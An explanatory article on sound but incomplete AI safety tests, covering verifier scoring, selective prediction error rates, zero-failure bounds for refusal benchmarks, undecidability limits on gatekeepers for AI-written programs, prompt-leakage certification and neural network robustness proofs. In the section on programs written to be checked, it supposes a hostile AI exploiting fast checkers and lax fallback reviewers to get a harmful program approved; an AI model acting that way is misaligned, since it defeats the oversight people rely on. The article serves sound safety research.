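# Safety tests that may abstain: soundness and coverage in AI verification, selective prediction and safety cases

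## What it means for a safety test to be sound, incomplete and free to abstain

AI assurance is the work of establishing, with evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a given use. Much of this work consists of tests, many of which can show that a system is safe, show that it is unsafe, or stop without a verdict. Examples include program checkers, tools that prove properties of neural networks, medical classifiers that refer doubtful scans to a radiologist, and written arguments in which a developer explains why a model could not cause a certain harm. The option to stop without a verdict makes a verdict of "safe" worth trusting, because a test that must always give an answer will sometimes have to guess. A *certifier* is any test that can declare a system, an input or a decision safe and may return no verdict.

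Neural network verification is a clear example. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a *specification*, the exact statement to establish, and tries to prove that the statement holds for every input in some range. The statement might be that a classifier will still label an image as a 7 after any change to its pixels within a small limit. Verifiers compete every year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring rules for 2026. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving the statement or for finding a counterexample, an input for which the statement is false. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and scores zero if it runs out of time, crashes or answers "unknown".

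*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if the property is true whenever the verifier returns "true", and as *complete* if it returns "true" whenever the property is true. The two are easy to confuse in the abstract, but a table makes the difference clear. Suppose a certifier examines 100 systems, 80 of them safe and 20 unsafe. These numbers are invented, and in practice we would not know in advance which systems are safe.

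| | Declared safe | Shown unsafe | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 52 | 0 | 28 | 80 |
| Truly unsafe | 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 52 | 8 | 40 | 100 |

This certifier is sound because no unsafe system appears in the column "declared safe". It is incomplete because it did not declare 28 of the 80 safe systems safe. The column "no verdict" counts *abstentions*, which make up 40% of cases. *Coverage*, the share of cases with a verdict, is the remaining 60%. *Certified recall*, the share of safe systems that the test declares safe, is 52 out of 80, or 65%. For a complete certifier, it would be 100%.

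In practice, we can see only the bottom row of such a table. Coverage is easy to report because it only requires counting verdicts. Certified recall is harder because it depends on whether the 40 undecided systems are actually safe, which the test failed to establish. Competition organisers have the same problem, since Ladner and colleagues note that they generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, which must produce a counterexample they can run.

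If the certifier were replaced with a program that prints "unknown" and stops, all 100 systems would land in the "no verdict" column. The program would be perfectly sound on any set of systems because it never declares an unsafe system safe. It would never lose a point in the competition, but its coverage and certified recall would both be zero. Soundness alone therefore doesn't show that a test is useful, and the claim that a test "has never wrongly cleared a system" means little without its coverage. Extra abstentions can never make a sound test unsound, so abstaining more is the easy choice for a designer who fears a false clearance. But each abstention sends a case to a *fallback*, such as human review or extra safeguards, which takes additional resources.

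Some incompleteness comes from short time limits or crude approximations, and better tools reduce it, but some is unavoidable. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proved that, for programs in general, no rulebook with machine-checkable evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one.

### Which verdict deserves the trust

Soundness applies to a particular verdict, and which one depends on the tool. When a program that searches for inputs a classifier gets wrong reports a fault, anyone can confirm it by rerunning the failing input. When it reports nothing, there may be no fault, or the search may have missed one. Pérez-Acle compares one-sided procedures of this kind to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it sounds. People can rely on a certifier when it gives the all-clear, but it may withhold the all-clear from a perfectly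 good system. This is why the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes sound verification as preventing missed violations while tolerating false alarms.

An operator who treats a failure to find faults as a clearance can clear unsafe systems. Szász and colleagues point out that any heuristic search for bad inputs becomes a complete verifier if it returns "true" whenever it finds none. Suppose a search exposes 8 of the 20 unsafe systems among the 100, and the operator labels the other 92 "safe". Every safe system is cleared, so certified recall is 100%, and every system gets a verdict, so coverage is also 100%. But 12 unsafe systems are cleared too. The search found as many faults as the sound certifier in the table, but the operator counted its null results as verdicts of "safe".

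Papers differ on which verdicts must be correct for an algorithm to count as sound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls an algorithm sound only if its proofs and counterexamples are both genuine. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the verdict "holds" be correct, and treats the reliability of "violated" as part of completeness, along with never answering "unknown". The narrower definition suits certifiers better, since their purpose is to avoid a false "safe".

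A sound solver may still be wrong when it returns "violated". Many verifiers compute outer bounds that are sure to contain a network's outputs over a range of inputs, rather than the exact outputs. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes the check for an image of a 7. The tool computes a lower limit on the network's score for "7" and an upper limit on its score for "1". If the first minus the second is positive, the tool certifies that no permitted alteration makes the network mistake the 7 for a 1. Suppose that under every permitted alteration the score for "7" stays above 4.0 and the score for "1" stays below 3.5, so the property holds. If each computed limit is too loose by 0.4, the tool gets 3.6 and 3.9. The difference is −0.3, which neither proves nor disproves the property. Boumazouza and colleagues call this a "don't know" state, but Liu and colleagues note that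 some solvers return "violated" here, although no violating input exists.

So "not certified" can mean either that the test has shown a system to be unsafe or that it reached no conclusion. Of the 48 uncertified systems in the table, 8 are of the first kind and 40 of the second. The 8 need repair. The 40 need more computing time, a sharper test or a fallback, and 28 of them are safe. Counting all the undecided systems as unsafe would wrongly reject those 28, while counting them all as safe would make the test unsound, because the other 12 are unsafe. The benchmark *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of problems for catching faulty verifiers, keeps the categories separate. It gives a verifier 100 seconds per instance and counts any instance without an answer by then as neither verified nor falsified.

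The fallback will probably also receive a harder mix of cases than the test did. In the table, 12 of the 40 undecided systems (30%) are unsafe, compared with 20% of all 100. This tends to happen when a test settles the easy cases and leaves the rest.

### Two error rates and one ambiguous word

The certifier in the table makes no mistakes. Many useful tests make some, and then "error rate" has two meanings. The distinction is sharpest in selective classification, where a classifier rejects the predictions in which its confidence is low. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, define both. What they call selective risk is the *conditional error*, the share of wrong verdicts among the verdicts given. Their generalized risk is the *unconditional error*, the share of wrong verdicts among all cases, with every abstention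 counted as harmless. The ordinary rule for joint probabilities ties the two together:

unconditional error = coverage × conditional error

Suppose a test gives a verdict on 60 of 100 systems and gets 3 of them wrong. Its conditional error is 3 in 60, or 5%, and its unconditional error is 3 in 100, or 3%, which is the conditional error multiplied by the 60% coverage. The developer then makes the test more cautious, so that it gives only 10 verdicts, 1 of which is wrong. The unconditional error falls from 3% to 1%, but the conditional error doubles to 10%. A reader who sees only the unconditional figure will think the test improved, even though each verdict is now less trustworthy. A test that always abstains has an unconditional error of zero, and its conditional error is undefined because it gives no verdicts.

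According to Traub and colleagues, a patient whose scan the system has accepted needs the conditional error, because it describes verdicts like the one that patient received. For comparing methods across all possible confidence thresholds, they prefer the unconditional error, because the conditional error leaves out rejected cases and, when averaged over thresholds, gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence. Someone deciding whether to rely on a certificate is in the same position as the patient, and needs the conditional error along with the coverage.

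"Coverage" has a second meaning in conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. There it means the probability that the set contains the true answer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the standard guarantee that this probability is at least 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the user chooses to tolerate. The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that swapping calibration cases with future cases would not change their joint distribution. It doesn't limit the size of the set, so a method that returned every possible label for every input would reach 100% conformal coverage, but nobody could act on its output. Rabanser suggests treating any set above a chosen size as an abstention. Under that rule, the same method would have zero coverage in the table's sense.

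### Proofs, samples and arguments

A verdict of "safe" can rest on a proof, a statistical bound or a reasoned argument, and these differ mostly in how they can be wrong. A proof covers every case inside its specification, including cases nobody has tested. It can mislead only if the proving tool has a bug or the specification omits something that matters, and neither error is due to chance or too little data.

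A statistical bound comes from a sample and allows a stated chance of error, even when the testers have done everything right. A test that relies on such a bound can therefore be "sound" only in the sense that it errs with at most that probability. The bound also applies only to cases that arise in the same way as the sample did.

Where neither a proof nor a statistical guarantee is available, developers can rely on reasoned argument. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. One common form for AI models is the *inability argument*, which holds that a model lacks the capability to cause a given harm. A safety case may include both proofs and statistics, but combining them requires judgement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the difficulty as one of aggregation, or deciding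 whether different kinds of evidence together justify deploying the model. In a safety case, abstention is a written statement, usually some version of "we cannot rule this out".

### How much a run without failures supports

The simplest statistical certifier runs a system n times and watches for failures. Suppose none occur. If every trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a large p that chance is tiny, and a clean run is good evidence against it. Choose a tolerated chance of error δ, say 5%, and reject every p for which a clean run would have been less likely than δ. The borderline value solves (1 − p)^n = δ, which gives the zero-failure bound:

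n clean independent trials support a failure rate below 1 − δ^(1/n), at confidence 1 − δ

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small medical trials. In their example, a drug causes some hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. They can conclude little more, and Carter and Woolson warn against assuming a treatment is harmless because no harm appeared in a small trial.

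After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Supporting a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. A rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000, and one below one in a million takes about 3 million. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would still refuse all 520 requests 59% of the time.

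A test can certify that a system fails less than 1% of the time by requiring it to complete 299 trials without a failure. This test is sound in the statistical sense because a system that fails exactly 1% of the time passes with a probability just under 5%. The test's certified recall is poor. A system with half the permitted failure rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes only 74% of the time. A system that does not pass has failed at least once, but a single failure in 299 trials does not show that its failure rate exceeds 1%, so the test should return "no verdict".

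The 5% is the chance that a given unsafe system passes. The share of certificates that are wrong, or conditional error, also depends on how many of the systems tested are unsafe. Suppose 90 out of 100 systems are unsafe, failing exactly 1% of the time, and the other ten are safe, failing 0.5% of the time. Four or five of the unsafe systems will pass by luck, along with about two of the safe ones, so about two in three certificates will be false.

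The bound depends heavily on the prompts being independent. Test writers often produce families of prompts by making small variations to a template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound loosens from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur cautions that putting the reduced count into the formula is an approximation, though the bound certainly loosens.

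The trials must also resemble the use that the certificate covers. Finding no failures on one distribution of prompts does not set an upper bound on the failure rate under another unless something links the two. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble what real attackers write, which Kaur did not test.

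Finally, the bound applies to one fixed system. If a failure occurs at trial 2,000 and the developer repairs it, the 1,999 clean trials apply only to the old version, and the count for the new one starts at zero.

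## Checking AI-written programs: why some safe ones can never be certified

An AI assistant submits a small program, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether to let it run. Pérez-Acle studies this decision under conditions that favour the gatekeeper, which knows the rules exactly, can read all of the code and has unlimited time. The assistant can write in any general-purpose language, with no limit on running time or memory. The gatekeeper relies on a *rulebook*, a certifier that backs every verdict with a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Certifying that a program is safe is harder than certifying that it performs a forbidden act. A certificate for a forbidden act can be a single number, the step at which the act occurs, because anyone can check it by running the program that far.

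### A program that tests Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742 and still unproved, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a short, readable program that checks each even number from 4 upward for two primes that add up to it, and performs the forbidden act if it finds a number with no such pair. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so certifying its safety would amount to proving the conjecture.

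Running the Goldbach program doesn't settle whether it is safe. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and the program behaved well in all of Pérez-Acle's test runs, the longest of which lasted a million steps. The same test caught a comparison program, built on the false claim that every square is below one million, at step 1,001. A gatekeeper that requires a certificate has to abstain on the Goldbach program.

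That abstention could end one day. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, also has a form in which a program can search for counterexamples. No gatekeeper could have cleared such a program until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Nobody yet understood the proof's many steps on the day of the release, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, but a certificate can be checked without anyone understanding it.

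The certificate must still prove the right statement. Karazoupis wrote a deliberately misleading Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, using a subtraction that stops at zero (*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). With that change, 3 + 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, and the proof passed all six kernel checks. A gatekeeper that accepted it as a proof of the conjecture would have cleared the Goldbach program on no evidence. To guard against this with the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to compare the proved theorem with a statement that experts had already vetted (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

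Pérez-Acle also suggests replacing Goldbach's conjecture with the Collatz conjecture, but this doesn't quite work. The Collatz conjecture holds that if we keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, we always reach 1. A starting number whose sequence grew forever would refute this, but a program following that sequence would never reach the forbidden act, so it could be safe even though the conjecture was false.

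### What evidence can confirm

Goldbach's conjecture is a single question that someone may yet answer, but the general result rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, we could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if the verdict is "runs forever", so either verdict would be wrong.

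We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. No procedure can confirm every program that runs forever without also wrongly confirming some that halt. If one could, we could use it while also running the program, and one of the two would always tell us whether the program halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the difficulty to everything programs compute. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that the theorem covers what a program does, not how its text looks. For example, it is easy to decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

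Rice's theorem shows that no gatekeeper can always reach a correct verdict, but it doesn't show which verdicts will be missing. Pérez-Acle identifies the missing verdicts for three rules: never perform the forbidden act, never let the published output depend on a secret bit, and eventually answer every input. The proof takes an arbitrary machine M and builds programs around it that comply or not depending on whether M halts.

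| Rule | Program built around M | If M never halts | If M halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act badly | Runs M silently; performs the act if M halts | Complies | Violates |
| Never leak | Runs M silently; publishes the secret if M halts | Complies | Violates |
| Never leak | If the secret is 0, publishes 0 at once; if it is 1, runs M and publishes 0 only if M halts | Violates | Complies |
| Always answer | On input n, runs M for n steps; loops forever if M has halted by then, otherwise answers | Complies | Violates |
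| Always answer | Runs M; answers if M halts | Violates | Complies |

A rulebook that certified every safe program and no unsafe one would certify the program in the first row exactly when M never halts. It would therefore confirm non-halting for every machine that never halts, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, no rulebook can confirm every case of the status that corresponds to M never halting, in any row, without also confirming some false ones.

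For the forbidden act, this rules out a complete list of safe programs but not of unsafe ones, because a gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the violation happens. For leaks and answers, it rules out both lists. A leak can consist of silence, as in the third row, and an observer cannot tell a program that has stopped from one that is slow.

Pérez-Acle also proved a general criterion for rules about visible behaviour. Evidence can confirm that a program belongs to a category only if a finite record of what it has done is enough to establish this, whatever it does later. "Publishes a signed attestation before acting" meets this condition, and Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to phrase them this way. But we learn much less about a program from a signed attestation than from a guarantee that it will never do harm.

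### One omitted program for every rulebook

Pérez-Acle argues that every sound rulebook fails to certify some safe program roughly as long as the rulebook itself. If the rulebook's checking procedure is n bits long, the program's length is n bits plus a constant. The program searches through all possible certificates for one that certifies the program itself as safe, and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, lets a program use its own code in this way.) If the rulebook certified the program, the search would succeed and the program would perform the forbidden act, so a sound rulebook never certifies it. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe.

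Pérez-Acle built this program for four simple sound certifiers that were 64 to 409 characters long. The constant part added another 938 to 949 characters, so "about n bits" is accurate only for much longer rulebooks.

Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can follow this argument, conclude that the omitted program is safe, and add it to the rulebook as a special case. The extended rulebook would then omit another safe program, and so on without end. "Never" here means that no single sound rulebook certifies every safe program, though each safe program could be certified by some sound rulebook.

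### Time limits

Real systems stop programs after a set time. If the limit is T steps, the gatekeeper only has to determine whether the program performs the forbidden act within T steps, which it can do by running the program for that long in a sandbox (an isolated environment). A checker that could answer sooner by reading the code would be more convenient.

No checker can do this and always be right. Consider a program that runs the checker on its own code, then performs the act if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". Any verdict that arrives while the program still has time to act on it is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore spend about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor, even though the program's length grows only with the logarithm of T. A faster checker must abstain or make mistakes on some programs.

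Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers, each against the program written to defeat it, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran its program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran its program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a gatekeeper could run any program until it repeats a state, but this can take too long to be practical. A program with just 64 bits of memory has 2^64 possible states, and going through them at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

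### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper may not need a verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that it *must* admit from those that it merely *may* admit. The gatekeeper then needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. The list can include any or none of the other safe programs. By the theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can meet its obligations exactly when some such list is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always tell whether a program is on it. If the gatekeeper may leave programs waiting indefinitely, it is enough that every program on the list has a certificate.

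One small example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A gatekeeper can recognise these programs from their text, and they obey all three rules. But if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, the impossibility result still applies. The guarantee is only as useful as the list of obligations, which people have to write for each application.

Simple lists can also leave out many safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on small finite models, where an exact answer is available for comparison. A list that admitted only models with no forbidden instructions had a certified recall of 71.9% on models with three states and 47.3% on models with five. For secrecy, the certified recall of a list that admitted only models that publish nothing fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

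### Complexity and leaking prompts

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a different kind of limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan considers a record x of one interaction with an AI system, containing the input, the output and the policy. The paper shows that any fixed sound proof system has a threshold such that, when n is above it, the system cannot prove "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n" for any x. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs, find the first one of this form and print its x. That program would need only about log n bits plus a constant, which is less than n when n is large, so the complexity of x could not be above n.

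Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above some level of complexity doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out proving compliance and high complexity together, and it is the complexity that can't be proved. If the policy requires an output to have an even number of characters, a checker can count them, however complex the output is. Pérez-Acle's omitted program is better evidence of a limit because the missing proof there is a proof of safety.

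*Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies a finite case, in which a language model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, prompts have a maximum length, and a fixed test determines whether a reply reveals a secret. Anyone can check a leaking prompt quickly by running it. Certifying that no prompt leaks is *co-NP-complete*, which means it is among the hardest of the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The proof uses a model that reveals its secret exactly when the prompt encodes a solution to a logical formula, so certifying the model means showing that the formula has no solution. Most complexity theorists believe that co-NP differs from NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. If they are right, no method can supply short, quickly checkable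 certificates for every leak-free model.

Trying every prompt works only when there are few of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 6 × 10^18 four-token prompts. To measure what partial testing misses, Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and recorded each model's reply to every prompt in a small set. In 30 cases where at least one of 4,096 prompts leaked the secret, an auditor who tried 256 prompts at random would miss every leak about 41% of the time.

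The difficulty of certification also depends on the model's design. Feng and Stiller found an efficient method for models in which every layer but the last uses only a short stretch of nearby text, and a single attention head (a component that combines information from across the text) then produces one of two answers. If two layers use the whole text, certification can become co-NP-complete again. Large language models typically have dozens of layers.

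### Programs written to be checked

All these theorems concern the worst case, and the programs in their proofs are odd. The safe program that a rulebook cannot certify searches forever and never produces anything, so it has no practical use. A programmer who wants approval can avoid writing such programs.

Pérez-Acle's simulations support this objection up to a point. They used 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. One test ran each program for 8 steps and permitted it if nothing bad happened. It missed none of the unsafe programs at the shortest length, but 30.2% at the longest. When the test ran for 64 steps it missed two programs in all, and from 128 steps onwards it missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction arises from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Methods that abstained when they lacked a certificate also did well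 on very short programs. Across all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, they certified 98.2% for safety without an error.

The test for secrecy wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of compliant programs, however long it ran. These programs published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret but at different speeds, so the two outputs differed whenever the test stopped.

Random strings of instructions poorly represent the programs an AI assistant writes, though. Ordinary software often waits far longer than 128 steps before it does something important, such as deleting old files at the end of the month. The simulations show that long delays seldom arise by chance, but they provide little evidence about how often programs are designed to have them.

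Type checkers are better evidence for the objection. A type checker reads a program before it runs and rejects operations that don't fit their data, such as dividing a number by a word. It will reject a harmless program whose faulty division is in a branch that never runs, because it doesn't determine which branches run. Programmers put up with this because they need only one version of each program to pass, and they can usually rewrite a rejected program so that it does.

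Other checkers work the same way. The Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small extensions to the kernel, accepts only programs it can prove safe. Proof-carrying code requires the program's author to supply the certificate, which becomes more realistic as AI systems get better at writing proofs. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no AI system can be both fully general and certifiably safe as it changes itself, but accepts that one fixed system can be verified at one moment. The theorems rule out a single algorithm that works for all systems, but they do not stop a developer from building a particular system together with its proof.

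An AI that wants to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper will not try to make the program checkable. If the gatekeeper must always answer quickly, the AI can exploit the worst case, as the seven defeated gatekeepers illustrate. A sound certifier that may abstain is safer, because a hostile program can make it abstain more often but cannot get a false clearance. The hostile program then goes to the fallback, where a reviewer who routinely approves programs the certifier could not settle would let it through.

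Type checkers also succeed partly because they check very few properties. A well-typed program can still delete the wrong files. Pérez-Acle's forbidden act is likewise a single event specified in advance. Someone has to decide which events to forbid before any of these methods can be applied.

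## Proving image classifiers robust: proved, refuted or undecided

An image classifier is much simpler than the programs in the previous section. It carries out a fixed number of arithmetic steps and stops, so an algorithm can always eventually determine whether the classifier obeys a given rule. Verifiers still abstain because this can take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

The rule researchers check most often is *local robustness*. It is a response to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier is locally robust at an image if no change within a radius ε alters the class it predicts. The radius usually limits each pixel value separately. These values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 allows all of them to change at the same time, each by up to two levels in either direction. An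 image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, use a stricter definition, under which the predicted class must also be the true one. An image that the classifier gets wrong even unaltered therefore violates the definition. This works for a test set, where the labels are known. For a new image, a verifier can establish only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

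Each certificate covers one image and one type of change. A proof about changes to pixel values, for example, does not cover a tilted camera. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe does cover camera movement, but only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Bounding a small network

A network small enough to check by hand shows how verifiers compute their bounds. Suppose an "image" is a single number x, equal to 0 before any change, and the radius is 2, so x can be anything from −2 to 2. The correct class always scores 1.5, and its only rival scores

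f(x) = ReLU(x+1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x−1)

ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The classifier is robust if f stays below 1.5. f is zero up to x = −1, rises to a peak of 1 at x = 0, and is zero again from x = 1 onwards. The classifier is therefore robust, but a verifier has to prove this without a graph.

*Interval bound propagation*, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. Since x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, ReLU(x+1) lies between 0 and 3. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x−1) between 0 and 1. We get an upper bound on f by taking the highest values of the terms we add and the lowest value of the term we subtract, which gives 3 − 0 + 1 = 4. This bound is correct but loose, because the intervals don't record that the terms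 depend on the same x. ReLU(x+1) reaches 3 only when x = 2, where ReLU(x) is 2 rather than 0.

*Linear relaxation* keeps some of the connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines in x. If the input z of a ReLU runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of ReLU(z) lies below the line that joins its two endpoints, u(z − l)/(u − l). It lies above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. For our network this gives

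- ReLU(x+1) ≤ 3(x+2)/4
- ReLU(x−1) ≤ (x+2)/4
- ReLU(x) ≥ x/2

so f(x) ≤ (x + 2) − 2(x/2) = 2. The slope of the lower line matters. We chose one half, but a slope of 0 or 1 would have given a bound of 4, no better than intervals. This is why some verifiers spend computing time on adjusting the slopes.

A bound of 2 is still too high to prove that f stays below 1.5. *Branch and bound* can tighten it by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each one separately. If we split at x = 0, then on the left half ReLU(x) and ReLU(x−1) are both zero, and ReLU(x+1) is at most (x+2)/2, which never exceeds 1. On the right half, ReLU(x+1) equals x + 1, ReLU(x) equals x, and ReLU(x−1) is at most x/2. Combining these gives f(x) ≤ 1 − x/2, which also never exceeds 1.

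| Method | Upper bound on f | Verdict on "f stays below 1.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | None |
| Linear relaxation | 2 | None |
| Linear relaxation, split at x = 0 | 1 | Proved |

Branch and bound also works with intervals, but if we keep halving every part that fails, it needs six parts to prove the claim, where linear relaxation needs two. Designers of verifiers often have to choose between bounds that are quick to compute but require many parts and slower bounds that require few.

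If the claim were "f stays below 0.9", splitting could not prove it, because f is 1 at x = 0. The verifier could refute the claim by trying that input. Branch and bound therefore continues until the bounds prove the claim on every part, some input violates it, or time runs out.

### Why a complete method still abstains

Splitting at x = 0 helped because it settled which side of zero the input of ReLU(x) was on. A ReLU whose input could still fall on either side is *unstable*. Once every ReLU is stable, the network is a linear function and its exact maximum is easy to find. A verifier that keeps splitting will eventually make every ReLU stable, so branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks given unlimited time.

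There can be too many combinations to check. Our network has three unstable ReLUs, which give at most eight combinations, and only four of those can occur. With 100 unstable ReLUs there could be about 10^30. Good bounds can let a verifier discard most of these without examining them, but this isn't guaranteed. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, every complete method will take impractically long on some networks.

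Earlier methods encode the problem with one yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) halved the number of these variables for the last layer and proved that the number for earlier layers cannot be reduced unless P = NP. For seven hard cases that had come close to the usual limit of 2,000 seconds, they raised the limit to 20,000. Their encoding settled all seven, but the slowest took more than three hours, and the networks had only a few hundred neurons.

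*Incomplete* verifiers avoid the problem by stopping once they have computed their bounds. Xu and colleagues compared several on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 100 correctly classified images for each network. DeepPoly and α-CROWN use linear relaxation, and α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes. PRIMA bounds groups of neurons together. Xu and colleagues' own verifier, Incomplete-LayerABS, treats the last three layers exactly and approximates the rest. The table shows how many images each verifier left undecided and how many timed out under the complete version of LayerABS.

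| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | DeepPoly | α-CROWN | PRIMA | Incomplete-LayerABS | Complete LayerABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 86 | 76 | 29 | 26 | 13 |
| 5 × 80 | 81 | 70 | 27 | 22 | 17 |
| 6 × 100 | 68 | 59 | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| 9 × 100 | 72 | 65 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 × 80 | 57 | 50 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The methods that returned fewer unknowns took longer. DeepPoly and α-CROWN averaged at most about five seconds per image, while PRIMA took between two and seven minutes. Incomplete-LayerABS was at least about a third faster than PRIMA on every network.

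Some of these unknowns are images on which the classifier is fragile. None of the four incomplete methods searches for counterexamples, so they report every fragile image as "unknown", however tight their bounds are. On the smallest network, complete methods found counterexamples for 13 images, all of which must be among PRIMA's 29 unknowns. Complete LayerABS also proved 75 images robust, compared with PRIMA's 71, so at least four of the 29 are robust images that PRIMA failed to certify. The other 12 remain undecided.

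The last two columns are surprisingly close. On the 10 × 80 network, the incomplete version proved 91 images robust, while the complete version proved 89, refuted one and timed out on ten. The incomplete runs treated one more layer exactly before stopping, while the complete runs spent their extra time on a search that often didn't finish. A complete verifier with a time limit is incomplete in practice, and may certify no more images than an incomplete one.

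The same gap appears with other specifications. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a digit classifier would keep its answers if its weights shifted slightly, as they do when engineers store them with fewer bits. With changes of 0.2% to one layer, roughly the rounding error of 8-bit storage, the paper's method certified 69 of 100 images and an older one certified 13. Each method left its remaining images undecided.

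### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also change the network so that simple bounds work better. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on training images. *Adversarial training* does the same on altered images, using a search to find the change within the radius that most increases the network's error. The search can miss the worst change, so the trained networks resist known attacks but have no guarantee of robustness.

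*Certified training* replaces the search with a bound. At each step it computes a limit on how bad the error could be anywhere within the radius, usually with intervals, and adjusts the weights to lower that limit. The network thus learns to be both robust and easy to prove robust. According to Kaulen and colleagues, intervals currently give the best results here even though their bounds are so loose. A recent method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the two kinds of error:

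training loss = α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss from adversarial search)

A larger α puts more weight on provability.

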